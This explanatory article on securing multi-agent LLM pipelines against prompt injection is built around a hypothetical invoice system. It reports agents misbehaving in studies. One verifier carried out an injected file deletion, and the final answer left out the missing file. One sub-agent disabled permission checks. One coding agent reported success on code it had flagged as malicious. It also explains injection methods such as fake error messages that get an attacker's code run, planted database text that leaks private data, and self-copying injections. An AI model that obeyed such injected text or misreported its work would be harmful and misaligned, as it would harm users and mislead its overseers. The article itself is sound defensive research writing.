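# Security and scope limits of LLM agents in multi-agent pipelines

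## How a multi-agent pipeline works and why text can take it over

A multi-agent pipeline is software that divides a job among several language models and passes text from one to the next. Developers build these pipelines for research, programming and office work. One model might read documents while another searches a database or sends out the result. Much of the text comes from outsiders, in emails, web pages and attachments. Language models cannot reliably distinguish the instructions they should follow from those that outsiders have planted in this text, so the sender of an email can sometimes steer the software that reads it. Security researchers call this attack prompt injection.

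### Models, tools, agents and orchestrators

A language model is a program that predicts how a text continues, one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. The text it receives for each prediction is its context. The context normally starts with a system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions, followed by the user's request.

On its own, a model only produces text. It acts through tools, which are functions in ordinary software that do things like look up an order or send an email. OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling* describes the exchange. The application sends the model a prompt and a list of tools. The model may reply with a tool call, which consists of a tool's name and the values to give it (its arguments). The application runs the matching code and sends back the output, typically as a string of text. The model then writes either an answer or another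 tool call. The model executes nothing in this exchange, so a developer can program the application to refuse a tool call before it takes effect.

An agent is a language model that can call tools and that ordinary software runs in a loop. *PIPETTE* (2026), a paper on testing agents against prompt injection, gives the loop a compact form. At step *t* the model receives the context

*H*ₜ = (*s*, *u*, *a*₁ … *a*ₜ₋₁, *o*₁ … *o*ₜ₋₁)

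where *s* is the system prompt, *u* is the user's task, the *a*'s are the model's earlier actions and the *o*'s are the results that the tools returned. From this the model produces its next action, *a*ₜ, which consists of some text and a set of tool calls. Software runs the calls, adds the result *o*ₜ to the context and starts the loop again, until the model produces an action with no tool call in it. The paper counts *s* and *u* as trusted and every *o* as untrusted, because the *o*'s bring in material from outside. All of them nevertheless sit in one *H*. An email that the agent opened at step 2 is still part of the input when the model picks its action at step 9.

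In a multi-agent pipeline, the orchestrator decides which agent acts next. It may be ordinary code or a model. An agent that receives its task from an orchestrator or from another agent is a sub-agent. Anthropic's engineering guide *Building effective agents* uses "workflow" for systems in which code fixes the path in advance, and "agent" for those in which a model directs its own process. Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov (2025), in *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code*, describe the same choice for groups of agents. In a round-robin system the agents act in a set order, while in a centrally orchestrated one a model picks the next agent after each report. They also divide the content of those reports into data, which is the substance of an agent's answer, and metadata, which is the status messages, error reports and progress notes that guide what happens next. A model acting as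 orchestrator reads both data and metadata as text.

### The invoice pipeline

A hypothetical company receives 1,000 supplier emails a day. In the first version of its pipeline, a model orchestrates all the work. It has six sub-agents, which are also models and write their reports in free text. Each morning an accounts clerk tells the orchestrator to process the day's supplier emails, pay the invoices that match an order, hold the rest, and log every decision.

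| Step | What the sub-agent reads | What it may do | Who can write its input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Collect | The mailbox, including attachments | Download messages and store files | Anyone who knows the address |
| 2. Route | The email and the names of its attachments | Assign the email to one of eight queues | The sender |
| 3. Read | The email and the attached invoice | Report the supplier, amount, order number and bank account | The sender |
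| 4. Match | The report from step 3, the order database and the supplier register | Search the company's records and report a match or a discrepancy | The sender, through the report; company staff, through the records |
| 5. Pay or hold | The orchestrator's instruction and the report from step 4 | Release a payment or hold the invoice | The orchestrator; the sender, through anything that earlier reports repeat |
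| 6. Log | All reports on the email | Write a log entry | Every earlier agent and, through them, the sender |

After each report the orchestrator chooses the next step, which helps when an email doesn't fit the usual pattern. If one attachment holds two invoices, the orchestrator can call the reading agent twice. If an order number is missing, it can have the matching agent search by supplier name instead. Anthropic recommends agents for problems like this, where nobody can predict the number of steps or code the path in advance. The drawback is that the orchestrator reads about 6,000 reports a day, if each email passes through each step once, and any of them may repeat a supplier's words.

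*Agent-Sentry* (2026), which proposes a way to limit what agents may do, sorts tools into categories that fit the table. Retrieval tools fetch information, and action tools change something outside the agent. A retrieval tool is trusted if it draws on sources under the company's full control, and untrusted if third parties can write the content it reads, as with email. The invoice pipeline has an untrusted retrieval tool at step 1 and a consequential action tool at step 5. The company can't drop either one, because the pipeline's purpose is to pay people based on what they send.

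### Why instructions and data run together

The name "prompt injection" comes from Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*. Willison discussed an example in which Riley Goodside asked GPT-3 to translate a sentence into French. The sentence was an instruction to ignore the directions above it and output a joke, and GPT-3 output the joke. Willison attributed the problem to developers building prompts by joining their own instructions and someone else's text into a single string.

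Willison compared prompt injection with SQL injection, an old attack on databases. When a program pastes a visitor's input into a database command, a visitor who types part of a command can get the database to run it. Programmers can reliably prevent this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the input separately so that the database never interprets the input as a command. Willison hoped for a similar fix for language models, but by April 2023 he had added a note that it looked extremely difficult, perhaps impossible, on the current architecture.

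In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains why the fix for SQL injection does not work for prompt injection. A database engine processes commands and stored values separately, so programmers can enforce a boundary between them. A language model only predicts the next token from all the text so far. Developers tag the system prompt, user input and tool output, and train models to weight them differently, but in his view these measures add a distinction that does not exist in the underlying technology.

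A model can confuse data with instructions even when there is no attacker. *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2024) describes an email assistant whose system prompt forbade it to act on requests in emails. The user asked for a summary. One email, a friendly note about a team event, asked for a reply to confirm, and the model called the tool that sends email.

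The same researchers proposed a measure of the problem. They take a task *s*, a piece of data *d* and a short probe instruction *x*, and run the model twice, once with *x* among the instructions and once with *x* inside the data. The separation score is the average difference between the two output distributions:

sep(*g*) = E[ *D*( *g*(*s*, *x*+*d*), *g*(*s*+*x*, *d*) ) ]

Here *g* is the model, with instructions as its first argument and data as its second, and *D* is any measure of how far two distributions differ. A model that simply joined its two inputs could score zero, because the position of *x* would make no difference. To estimate the score in practice, Zverev and colleagues use probes whose answers are easy to recognize in the output. For example, one task asks for the sentiment of a business report that contains a question about the name for a group of crows. If the word "murder"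 appears in the output, the model has answered the question instead of classifying the text. The practical score counts only cases where the model answers the probe when it is in the instructions. It is the share of those cases in which the answer disappears when the probe is moved to the data. Over 9,160 test items, they found no model with high separation, and prompt engineering and fine-tuning either helped little or made the models less useful.

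Those tests used 2024 models and harmless probes. Newer models ignore many crude injections, but there is reason to doubt that they do so by tracking where text came from. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) examined the internal representations of several models and found that these follow the style of a passage more than the tag around it. The models represent text that sounds like a user's request as one, even when the tag marks it as tool output. An attacker can't change the tags, because the software supplies them, but can write in any style.

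### What injected text can change

In a direct injection, the attacker is the user and types the hostile text into the prompt, as Goodside did. In an indirect injection, the attacker never touches the system and instead places the text where a model will retrieve it while working for someone else. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced indirect prompt injection and lists email as one delivery route. Email is among the most convenient routes because the attacker chooses the moment and the recipient. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) treats both kinds as one attack. The distinction still matters for the invoice pipeline. Its only user is the clerk, who works for the company, so the attacks to worry about are indirect.

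The distinction between control flow and data flow matters more for design. Control flow is which actions a system takes and in what order, and data flow is the movement of values into those actions. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of an assistant told to send today's schedule to the user's boss. Before reading anything, the assistant decides to read the calendar and then email the boss. A hostile calendar entry can no longer add a third action, but it can still rewrite the body of the email. They describe fixing the actions in advance as a form of control-flow integrity, which means that untrusted content cannot add actions to those set by trusted instructions.

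An attacker could use an invoice to attack either flow. Text in the attachment might lead the orchestrator to call the payment agent before the matching agent has run, which changes the control flow. Alternatively, all six steps might run in order, but the payment might go to an account number the attacker supplied. Control-flow integrity would stop only the first attack.

Some cases fall between the two. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026), on tracking information through agents, considers untrusted text used as a condition, as when an agent runs a certain tool if an email contains the word "urgent". The sender then controls whether the tool runs, although none of the sender's text appears in the tool call, and an auditor who has only the logs will struggle to connect the call to the email. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) adds what it calls judgement manipulation,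 which involves no instruction. Suppose a supplier's invoice exceeds the order by £900 and the covering email falsely says that the buyer agreed to the increase by telephone. A model that judges discrepancies has to consider explanations. Even a perfect separation of instructions from data would not help, because the lie is data and the model has used it as data.

### The confused deputy

A version of this problem existed long before language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes an accident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler and choose a file for its debugging output. The compiler also kept usage statistics in a system directory, so the staff had given it permission to write there. The company's billing file was in the same directory. When a customer named the billing file as the destination for debugging output, the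 operating system confirmed that the compiler had permission, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

The customer did not have permission to write to the billing file, but the compiler did. The compiler could not specify that it was using the company's authority to write statistics and the customer's to write debugging output. A program becomes a confused deputy when someone without its authority gets it to use that authority on their behalf. Hardy's remedy was the capability, a reference that identifies a file and carries permission to write to it. The customer would then have had to give the compiler a capability for the billing file, which the customer did not have.

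In the invoice pipeline, the payment agent holds the company's authority to release money, and the sender supplies the account number. The compiler performed its usual actions in their usual order and only one value was wrong, so a guarantee about control flow alone would not have protected the billing records. Triedman and colleagues got real multi-agent frameworks to run an attacker's code. They class their attack as another case of the confused deputy, because sub-agents pass on an outsider's request as if it were their own report. David C thinks language models are in a worse position than the compiler was. Programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but he calls a model "inherently confusable" and advises designers to limit what a successful attack can reach.

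### The design question and its two measures

In a reasoning role, a model's open-ended output decides what the system does next. A mechanical task, such as choosing one of eight queues or writing a log entry, has a fixed set of permitted outcomes. The orchestrator in the first version of the invoice pipeline has a reasoning role. Routing is a mechanical task, but the routing agent reports in free text to a model that acts on the report, so it too can pass on a supplier's words that influence the next action. Whoever designs or approves such a pipeline has to decide which steps to leave to a model's judgement and what conditions those steps must meet.

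David C relays a strict rule from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista, under which a model that processes text from some party has its privileges reduced to that party's. A model that reads supplier email could then not use the payment tool. However, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* that many real tasks require an agent to choose its actions based on what it finds along the way. They argue that most benchmarks omit these tasks, which makes defences that block such information look better than they are.

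Researchers measure both sides of this trade-off. Attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that achieve the attacker's goal, and utility is the share of legitimate tasks that the system completes. *AgentDojo* (2024), a test environment for agents under prompt injection, measures utility both with and without attacks. A task completed during an attack counts only if the attack had no side effects. If testers send the invoice pipeline 200 hostile invoices and four lead to a payment into the wrong account, the attack success rate is 2%. If it handles 930 of 1,000 ordinary emails correctly, its utility is 93%. Both figures are needed because a pipeline that held every invoice would block all fraudulent payments but also leave suppliers unpaid.

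A low attack success rate can also be misleading when an attacker can easily make many attempts. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, an attacker who sends 100 emails has a 63% chance that at least one works. In a mailbox that receives 1,000 messages a day, 100 more over a few weeks would be hard to notice.

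## Tracing how a hidden instruction reaches the orchestrator

Text that an attacker emails to the invoice pipeline must pass through at least one sub-agent's report, and possibly several, before it reaches the orchestrator. A designer should map the pipeline to see where the text can end up before choosing any defence.

### Mapping the routes

The map starts with a list of every place where someone outside the company can put text. *ARGUS* (2026), a paper on defending agents against prompt injection, lists the surfaces through which outside content enters an agent's loop: tool descriptions, tool results, retrieved documents, stored memory, installed skills (packages of instructions and scripts that extend an agent) and messages from other agents. The designer then follows the text from each source through every handover and notes whether the next component receives the original, a summary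 or a few fixed fields. Finally, the designer marks each point where the text reaches a component with authority, meaning it can choose the next action, change a record or send something out of the company.

The checklist in *Hijacking multi-agent systems in your PajaMAS*, a guide by the security firm Trail of Bits, also includes marking loops and shared memory. In one of the guide's working demonstrations, a web page led a browsing agent to store a false user preference. When the user later asked about a different page, that preference made the browsing agent pass the page's code to another agent that could run it. A map of either request alone would not have shown the connection between them.

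For the first version of the invoice pipeline, the map looks like this.

| Text an outsider can write | How it travels | Where it meets authority |
|---|---|---|
| Subject and body of an email | The routing and reading agents repeat parts of it in their reports | The orchestrator, which picks the next agent |
| Names of attachments | The routing agent mentions them in its report | The orchestrator |
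| Contents of attachments, including text that a human reader would not see | The reading agent's report, then the matching agent's | The orchestrator, then the payment agent |
| Error messages that quote a damaged or disguised file | The collecting or reading agent passes them on as a status report | The orchestrator, which looks for a way round the error |
| Notes in the supplier register that staff copied from a supplier's form | The matching agent's report | The orchestrator, then the payment agent |
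| Earlier log entries that repeat a supplier's words | The orchestrator reads them if it looks up past dealings | The orchestrator, possibly weeks later |

The supplier register is easy to overlook because only staff can write to it, but some of what they write comes from suppliers. The map also shows a shorter route that bypasses the matching agent. Once hostile text is in the reading agent's report, it needs only one more hand-over to reach the payment agent, because the orchestrator can call that agent at any time.

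### Control-flow hijacking

In March 2025 Triedman and colleagues showed that an attacker can manipulate a multi-agent system with text that imitates an error message. In their simplest example, a user asks the system to show the contents of a file. The orchestrator passes the request to a file-reading agent, which opens the file and accurately reports its contents. The file contains the attacker's code and a fake permission error, worded as if the system must run the file before anyone can read it. The orchestrator treats the error as a genuine system message and has the code-execution agent run the file. The researchers call this attack control-flow hijacking because it changes which agent acts next.

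They tested it on three open-source frameworks, AutoGen, Crew AI and MetaGPT, changing the default settings as little as possible. They tried three of AutoGen's orchestrators: Magentic-One, a model that keeps a ledger of the task; Selector, a model without a ledger; and round-robin, which runs the agents in a fixed order. In the main test, the user asked about a web page that redirected the system to a file containing a reverse shell, a program that gives an attacker remote control of the computer. The researchers used three formats of fake error and two wordings of the user's request, and ran each combination ten times, so each percentage below is based on 60 runs.

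| Orchestrator | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemini 1.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGen, Magentic-One | 58% | 88% | 88% | 33% |
| AutoGen, Selector | 65% | 98% | 78% | 38% |
| AutoGen, round-robin | 73% | 100% | 73% | 60% |
| Crew AI | 62% | 43% | not tested | not tested |
| MetaGPT | 90% | 88% | 14% | 2% |

Triedman and colleagues give average success rates of 45% to 64% for this attack. They seem to have swapped their AutoGen averages with those for a separate test using local files, because each set matches the other test's results. Simple means of the table's rows for this attack range from about 49% for MetaGPT to about 77% for AutoGen's round-robin.

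The 100% result came from a system with a fixed order of agents. A fixed order does not prevent control-flow hijacking, even though no model chooses which agent goes next. In a round-robin system, the code-execution agent always gets a turn, it can see part of what the earlier agents wrote, and its actions are not fixed in advance. A fixed order is therefore weaker than control-flow integrity, which also fixes what each agent may do.

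Other versions of the attack worked less often. On AutoGen, the attack succeeded about 20% of the time on average when a single web page held both the fake error and the code, and about 30% when the page showed the redirect message only as a screenshot. On Crew AI, attempts to steal personal data, which takes more steps, succeeded in 3% to 65% of runs, depending on the models and the delivery method.

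### Why resistant agents do not make a resistant system

Triedman and colleagues argue that the attack works even when the individual agents resist prompt injection. For comparison, they tested three injection templates from earlier research on the same systems, and these succeeded in at most 1% of runs. Systems using GPT-4o never opened a reverse shell when asked directly, but the fake errors led them to run the attacker's code in 58% to 90% of web tests.

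This happens because the system divides the work so that no single agent sees an outsider asking for something dangerous. The file-reading agent does nothing wrong by reporting an error. The orchestrator reads only a status report from one of its own agents, not the hostile file, and part of its job is to find ways round errors. By the time the attacker's request reaches the code-execution agent, it has become an order from the orchestrator.

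Malicious code can still run even when one of the agents notices the problem. In several Crew AI runs, the coding agent recognized the code as malicious and wrote warnings into it, but reported success to the orchestrator, which then had the code run. In an AutoGen run, the coding agent refused to produce malicious code. The file-reading agent then wrote its own reverse shell with a note not to execute it, and the code-execution agent executed it.

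The comparison with earlier injections is imperfect because the three templates were generic, whereas the researchers wrote the fake errors for multi-agent systems. Some of the gap may come from better attack writing. The Gemini models also opened reverse shells on request about 40% of the time, so they are poor examples of resistant agents, and GPT-4o's refusals are better evidence for the argument.

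In the invoice pipeline, the equivalent would be an attachment that imitates a notice from the matching system. In it, an attacker might claim that the order database is unavailable and that a standing procedure allows payment without a match. The reading agent would correctly include the notice in its report, because the attachment does contain it. If the orchestrator treated the notice as genuine, it would skip step 4 and call the payment agent.

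All four models tested date from 2024, so the percentages are not estimates for later models. Others have found the same weakness. Trail of Bits reproduced the attack in Google's Agent Development Kit but did not measure a success rate. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) describes 14 ways to inject text into a multi-agent system and reports a 31% success rate for injections passed between agents.

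### One injection, several agents

A hijacked system can also leak data that the attacker has no permission to see. In *OMNI-LEAK*, Naik, Culligan and colleagues (2026) built a small office system with an orchestrator, an agent that queries a staff database and an agent that sends email. The database has a public table and a private one, which contains social security numbers. Software checks each user's privileges, and for an ordinary user the database agent can't access the private table or find out that it exists. An attacker with ordinary access therefore couldn't get the numbers by asking for them, however they worded the request.

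The attacker instead plants an instruction in a text field of the public table. When a user with full privileges later asks a harmless question, such as which department a colleague works in, the database agent reads the planted text along with the answer. It follows the instruction and retrieves the social security numbers, which the user's privileges allow, then tells the orchestrator that they must be sent to a certain email address. The orchestrator passes this request to the email agent, which sends the numbers. The access control works as intended throughout. This is another confused deputy problem, but the misused authority belongs to the privileged user rather than the compiler.

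Naik and colleagues tested five models with ten planted texts, each in one version that used knowledge of the database's layout and one that did not. With five harmless questions, three sizes of database and ten repetitions, this gave 3,000 runs per model. They counted an attack as successful only if the right data arrived at the right address. Their measure is the expected number of user queries per successful leak,

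*E* = ⌈ total runs / successful runs ⌉

so a low *E* means a vulnerable system. GPT-4.1-mini leaked once in every 4 to 9 queries, depending on the database and the version of the attack. Gemini 2.5 Flash leaked once in 9 to 20 and GPT-4.1 once in 17 to 56. o4-mini leaked once in all 3,000 runs and Claude Sonnet 4 never did. Hiding the database's layout from the attacker made only a modest difference. In a variation without the email agent, where the attack was to copy the private data into the public table, Claude Sonnet 4 leaked too, between once in 78 queries and once in 500. A model that withstands one form of an attack may fail against another.

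Even a success rate of 1 in 500 matters when the planted text stays in place. Naik and colleagues point out that a company of 100 people could reach 500 queries within five days. Notes in the supplier register also stay in place. A hostile email has one chance to work each time someone sends it, but a hostile note has another chance whenever the matching agent opens the record. If a supplier sends 20 invoices a day, the note has 500 chances in 25 days.

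The researchers also mixed the most and least robust models. With GPT-4.1-mini as the orchestrator and Claude Sonnet 4 in the other roles, most settings produced no leak, and the rest took at least 84 queries. With the roles reversed, a leak took 6 to 16 queries, because GPT-4.1-mini had paraphrased the planted instruction in a way that hid its purpose and Claude Sonnet 4 did not detect it. In this experiment, the expensive model therefore lost most of its resistance when it was the orchestrator and the cheap model filled the other roles, which is the obvious arrangement for a company that might want to save money on reading 1,000 emails a day.

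Protecting every agent is not enough either if each one is protected separately. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) tested a similar system in which every agent had CaMeL, a defence that fixes an agent's actions before it reads untrusted text. CaMeL blocked attacks in the OMNI-LEAK set-up that depended on changing an agent's own plan, but a different injection got through. The orchestrator and the database agent followed exactly the same plans with the injection as without it, while the notification agent's plan gained a step that emailed data out. Presumably the planted text had reached that agent inside its task, which an agent normally trusts. Checking only the database agent, where the hostile text entered, would have revealed nothing wrong.

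### A second agent as a check

An obvious response is to have another agent check the work. *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how much this helps with recent models. The researchers studied how orchestrators choose among sub-agents and whether orchestrators stop relying on one that gives bad advice. In each of 1,890 tasks, an orchestrator could consult four sub-agents about a job with a built-in risk, such as a web page with an injected instruction or a skill with harmful code. The researchers secretly gave one sub-agent a risky goal, while the other three worked for the user. They ran eight models as orchestrators, including GPT-5.6-Sol and Kimi-K3, in three harnesses (the software that runs agents and carries messages between them).

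The orchestrator still acted on the risky response in an average of 72% of cases where another sub-agent contradicted it. The rate ranged from 48% to 100% across the 16 combinations of model and harness. The researchers planted the sub-agent that gave the risky response, so these rates measure what happens after a sub-agent has gone wrong, not how often an attack succeeds. A model scored the runs, and it agreed with human experts on this outcome in 93% of a 96-run sample.

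The problem arose partly because orchestrators relied on labels describing the model behind each sub-agent, which the researchers could falsify. When they reversed the labels showing which sub-agents belonged to the orchestrator's own model family, the share of tasks in which the orchestrator obtained the risky response rose from 26% to 75%. Hiding the labels was the most consistent of the three remedies they tried. Proving the labels genuine left more harm at the end of the task in every harness, apparently because it made the orchestrator more confident in labels that were unrelated to whether the advice was safe.

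In one run, a check failed completely. A user asked for a summary of programming advice from a web page that contained an injected instruction to delete a file. The first sub-agent deleted the file and returned the advice. The orchestrator then asked a second sub-agent to verify the work. The second sub-agent fetched the page again, confirmed that the title, headings and topics were correct, and carried out the deletion too. The final answer did not mention the missing file. Only one of the four sub-agents had the attacker's goal, so at least one of these two was working for the user and followed the injected instruction anyway.

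The verifier in that run read the same hostile text as the worker and had the same power to act on it. In another run, a sub-agent added a rule to the system's memory that switched off permission checks for certain folders. The verifier correctly confirmed the rule's wording and position but did not consider what the rule would do.

When a worker and a checker are exposed to the same hostile text, the checker may add almost no protection. Suppose each agent misses one hostile invoice in ten. If their mistakes are independent, both miss 1% of hostile invoices. If the same text fools both, the figure is close to 10%.

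In the experiments, orchestrators adopted unsafe advice less often with an independent check (35% of tasks) than without one (64%). Among tasks where all four sub-agents answered and at least one objected, the risk still took effect in 13% when the correction came before the first action and 57% when it came later. The orchestrator continued to prefer the risky response in 24% of tasks when the correction came from its own model family and 3% when it came from another. Mao and colleagues did not assign tasks to these groups at random, so easier tasks may account for some of the differences. But the importance of timing is hard to dispute, since 96% of the harmful actions that went through were never undone.

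They also tested a compulsory check before any change, using one orchestrator model. It improved six of their eight safety and performance measures in two of the harnesses. In the third, OpenClaw, six got worse. OpenClaw often failed to deliver the sub-agents' answers to the orchestrator, and the check can't help when its result doesn't arrive. In OpenCode, where the check helped, the average time per task rose from 153 to 341 seconds.

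This is a reason not to give the invoice pipeline a seventh agent that rereads the email and reports whether the payment looked right. A second opinion is more useful if it comes before the payment, from a different family of model, and from an agent that can't release money itself. It also needs a definite question to answer, such as whether the bank account is the one in the supplier register, though a question that specific may not need a model at all.

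### Injections that copy themselves

The attacks described so far depend on each agent happening to repeat the attacker's text, but an attacker can also include an instruction to repeat it. *Prompt Infection* (Lee and Tiwari, 2024) introduced this attack between language-model agents. Each agent that follows the injection also copies it into its output, so the next agent receives all of it. According to Triedman and colleagues, these injections led systems running on GPT-4o to take harmful actions, such as leaking data or producing scams, more than 80% of the time.

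An experiment by Cohen and colleagues, which Triedman and colleagues also describe, is closer to the invoice pipeline. It simulated a company in which every employee's email program used a language model. A self-copying message spread from program to program and extracted confidential data. How well it worked depended on the model and on how the programs retrieved old emails.

An injection can spread between agents that never exchange messages. In *CARI* (2026), a study of attacks on coding agents, an injection led one agent to collect the victim's IP address and write a new test file containing an equivalent injection. A new agent with no memory of the first ran the file, collected the IP address and wrote another file for the next agent. With GPT-5.4-mini and with Codestral-2508, the injection passed through all five hand-overs tested. The study presents this as evidence that such a chain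 is possible and does not estimate how often it would succeed.

In the invoice pipeline, the log could serve the same role as the test file. If the orchestrator consults old log entries, and the logging agent can copy a supplier's words into them, an injection that arrives on Monday can affect how Thursday's invoices are processed, even if the company has deleted the original email by then. The map therefore has to include the places where a pipeline stores text that it will read later.

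### Injections found in the wild

All these attacks took place in experiments. Evidence of what real attackers do comes mainly from the public web, where researchers can search for injections on a large scale. In April 2026 Google published a study of Common Crawl, an archive that captures 2 to 3 billion web pages each month. Google searched for typical phrases, used its Gemini model to discard pages that only discussed prompt injection, and had people review the rest. Many of the injections were pranks or attempts to make AI systems recommend a business. Some website owners wanted to influence summaries of their pages or keep AI systems away. A small number of injections tried to steal data, and others tried to delete the files of anyone whose AI assistant read the page.

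Google found little sophistication, and most of the malicious examples looked like experiments by individuals. The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google gave no absolute numbers, so the increase is hard to interpret. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* notes that researchers at Forcepoint, a security company, published evidence of live injections in the same week.

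In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026), Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and their colleagues searched 1.2 billion URLs from Common Crawl and confirmed about 12,000 injections on 9,676 pages, or roughly eight pages in a million. Other sources brought the total to 15,387 injections. Of these, 95% came from 54 templates, and about 70% were in parts of a page that a browser does not display, such as comments and metadata.

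The researchers then had 13 models summarize pages containing these injections. Compliance peaked at 8% of trials, among smaller models that received the page as plain text. When the input kept the page's structure, compliance fell to between 0.2% and 1.1%. This matters for step 3 of the invoice pipeline because software that turns an attachment into plain text removes the signs that a passage was invisible, or was a comment rather than part of the invoice.

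These studies are weak evidence about the risk to a company's mailbox, partly because neither covered email, most of which is private. Both found injections by searching for known phrases, and 99% of those that Khodayari and colleagues confirmed were direct attempts to override the model's task. Such a search could easily miss a fake error message of the kind Triedman and colleagues used, which need not contain any of those phrases. Someone who sends an invoice also knows a good deal about what the recipient's software is for, whereas people who plant text on a web page don't know which system will read it.

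## Deciding which steps need a model's reasoning

In the first version of the invoice pipeline, a model performs every step and another model chooses the order, so text from a supplier can reach a component with authority at almost any step. A few lines of code could replace some of these models. Doing so eliminates routes for hostile text, so it makes sense to decide which steps need a model before working out how to protect the remaining models.

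### Four questions for each step

The most useful test of whether a step needs a model's reasoning is whether a new clerk could do it from written instructions, without using judgement. The clerk could follow "Pay if the amount and the bank account match our records", but would need judgement to follow "Decide whether the supplier's explanation is reasonable".

A step usually needs a model because its input is free text. Code can compare two amounts, but it can't reliably find the amount on an invoice with an unfamiliar layout. The decision also depends on risk, which is higher if an outsider can write the input or if nobody can undo the action.

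If someone can write the rule for a step, code should do it, regardless of the other answers. If nobody can, the step may need a model, and the other answers determine how much authority that model can safely have. A model that reads free text from an outsider should not take an irreversible action. If a step seems to require both, the designer should split it so that the model reads the text and code or a person takes the action.

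| Step | Can someone write the rule? | Is the input free text? | Can an outsider write it? | Can someone undo the action? | Who should do it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Collect | Yes: save every message and attachment | Yes, but the step does not interpret it | Yes | Yes | Code |
| 2. Route | Only in part: there are eight queues, but endless ways to word an email | Yes | Yes | Yes, staff can move the email | A model that can only name a queue |
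| 3. Read | No, because layouts vary | Yes | Yes | Yes, it changes no company records | A model that can only fill in four fields |
| 4. Match | Yes for an exact match, no for a discrepancy that needs explaining | No for the four fields, yes for an explanation | Yes | Yes, until step 5 | Code for exact matches, a model or a person for discrepancies |
| 5. Pay or hold | Yes: pay after a match, otherwise hold | No, if step 4 returns a fixed result | Only the values, such as the amount | A hold, yes; a payment, often not | Code |
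| 6. Log | Yes: record each decision and the reason for it | No, if earlier steps return fixed values | Only the values | Yes, with a correcting entry | Code |

The ordinary path no longer uses four of the six models, including the one that releases money. Releasing money is the most consequential step, but a simple rule can handle it because the hard part of paying an invoice, checking that it is genuine and correct, happens earlier.

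A step is reversible only if an error in it is caught before anything irreversible depends on it. Staff can move a misrouted email only if they notice it. The reading step changes no records, but a wrong account number from step 3 becomes a wrong payment if nothing compares it with the supplier register before step 5.

In the table, only the discrepancy at step 4 needs open-ended reasoning. The table does not cover the orchestrator, which chooses the order of the steps. For an ordinary email that order never changes, so by the same test the orchestrator should be code.

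### The case for code as orchestrator

In a December 2024 guide, Anthropic distinguished workflows from agents, while its customers used the word "agent" for both. It advised finding the simplest solution, often a single model call, and adding complexity only when this demonstrably improved the results. The distinction was never sharp, since one of the guide's workflows has a central model, the orchestrator, that divides a task into parts and delegates them. The guide also recommended agents for trusted environments, which excludes a mailbox that anyone can write to.

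Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-Code*, take the firmer position that when a task has a known structure, a program should control it and call a model only for particular judgements. Looping, branching, ordering steps and stopping all require exact execution. A programming language guarantees this, so a loop written to run eight times runs eight times. A language model samples its output from a probability distribution, and when it acts as the orchestrator, its decisions about what to do next are sampled too.

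Their example task is to fetch eight web pages, summarize each one and write a report. A three-line loop can fetch the pages. A model running the same loop may fetch the first page twice, skip the fifth, or start the report too early. Software can make a model more repeatable by always taking its most probable output, but a repeatable model can still skip the fifth page every time. The argument therefore depends on models making mistakes in controlling the steps, and randomness is only one cause of those mistakes.

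Qi and colleagues consider several remedies and find that each leaves the decision with the model. Better prompts make mistakes rarer. A fixed answer format guarantees that the model's choice of next step is well formed, but the choice can still be wrong. If the model writes a plan first, the plan can be bad, and software will still carry it out. This last objection is weaker for security than for reliability, because a supplier can't have influenced a plan that the model made before reading any untrusted text, even if the plan is wrong.

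Qi and colleagues also point out that an orchestrating model's input grows with every step, because it must include what has happened so far. In their design, each call to a model is an ordinary function call that receives the chain of calls leading to it. When the call finishes, its parent keeps only a short summary. This limits how many later calls receive a hostile passage in full, although Qi and colleagues do not present it as a defence, and a summary can still carry an instruction.

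Code can orchestrate a pipeline without fixing the sequence of stages in advance. The program can ask a model which stage should come next, then run that stage only if it is on an allowed list. For a more open task, such as looking for security problems in code, the program can run a loop in which the model chooses each step, while the program limits the number of steps and decides when to stop.

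The argument so far is about reliability. A fixed order of steps is not enough for security, as Triedman and colleagues' attacks on round-robin systems showed. Moving the invoice pipeline's orchestrator into code protects the payment only if the steps themselves also have fixed actions.

### How mistakes add up over many steps

The reliability argument relies on compounding. If a model makes the right control decision with probability *p* at each step, and the steps are independent, the probability that all *n* decisions are right is

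*P* = *p*ⁿ

A model that gets each step right 99% of the time completes 50 steps without a mistake about 61% of the time and 100 steps about 37% of the time. A more accurate model delays this decline but does not prevent it. At 99.9% per step, the figures are 95% and 90%, but the probability falls to 37% after 1,000 steps.

Invoice runs are short, at six decisions per email, so an orchestrator that gets 99% of decisions right handles 94% of emails without a mistake. About 59 emails a day still contain at least one mistake, compared with about six for a 99.9% orchestrator. A mistake on one email does not normally affect the next, so daily errors grow in proportion to the number of emails, a much milder effect than the compounding of errors in one long run.

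The formula also assumes that mistakes are independent and never repaired, and both assumptions are probably false. Suppose a model is always right on nine tasks out of ten and right only 90% of the time at each step of the tenth. Its average is still 99% per step, but it completes about 90% of 50-step tasks rather than the 61% the formula gives, because the mistakes fall on the same few tasks. This clustering improves average reliability but weakens security. Someone who finds out which emails confuse the orchestrator can send more of them, so average accuracy on ordinary mail is a poor guide to how often the attack will work.

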